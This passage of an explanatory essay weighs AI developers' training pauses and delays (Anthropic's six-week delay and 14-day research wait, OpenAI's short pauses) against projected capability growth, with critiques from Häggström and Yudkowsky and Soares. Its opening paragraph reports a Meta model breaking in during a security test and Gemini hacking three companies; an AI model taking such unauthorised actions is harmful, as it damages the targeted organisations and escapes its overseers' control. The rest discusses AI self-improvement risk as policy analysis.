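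Other developers have had similar incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports a break-in by a Meta model during a security test, and Google's disclosure in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. Google disclosed the hacks after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. For four months, nobody outside Google could have treated them as a reason to slow down.

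On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which had let the company move staff to security work and fix over 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

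The table shows how much each delay would hold back capability if it stopped all progress and horizons otherwise doubled every four months.

| Delay | Length | Growth in time horizon held back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 1.06 times |
| OpenAI's August pause | 2 weeks | 1.08 times |
| Anthropic's delay of its next model | At least 6 weeks | At least 1.27 times |
| The extra time Amodei asked for in September | 1 to 2 years | 8 to 64 times |

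The first three figures are probably too high, because each pause covered only some of the company's work. For example, OpenAI moved most of the computing power it took from Astra in August to other models. None of these pauses came close to the year that Gan's model relies on.

Anthropic's other measure targets the feedback between AI and AI research. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on more capable models. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days and says Anthropic may extend its wait.

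Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop.

A rough calculation supports him. The company can keep doing research with its previous model during the wait. If the new model would make research twice as fast, a 14-day wait delays progress by seven days. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and the dangerous level. Six such waits would then add six weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add six to nine months, still less than the year or two Amodei asked for in September.

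Amodei defends the delay by arguing that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) quotes his view that stopping development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also wants laws that would block the training or release of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Such a law could slow competitors too, whereas a voluntary wait delays only Anthropic.

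The disagreement over pace is partly about whether safety research works. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so careful developers can reduce it. *What if AI is developed only slowly*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues instead that slower development would still lead to catastrophe. Whether AI becomes dangerous in six months or progress stalls for years, it would eventually pass the point where people can keep up.

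If the pessimists are right that safety research at the companies will achieve very little, Gan's model gives them a reason to oppose a modest slowdown, which would keep dangerous models in use for longer. It gives them less reason to oppose an early halt, because the models in use during it would still be fairly safe. But the halt would have to last until people found another way to make stronger AI safe, and no company has paused for more than a few weeks.
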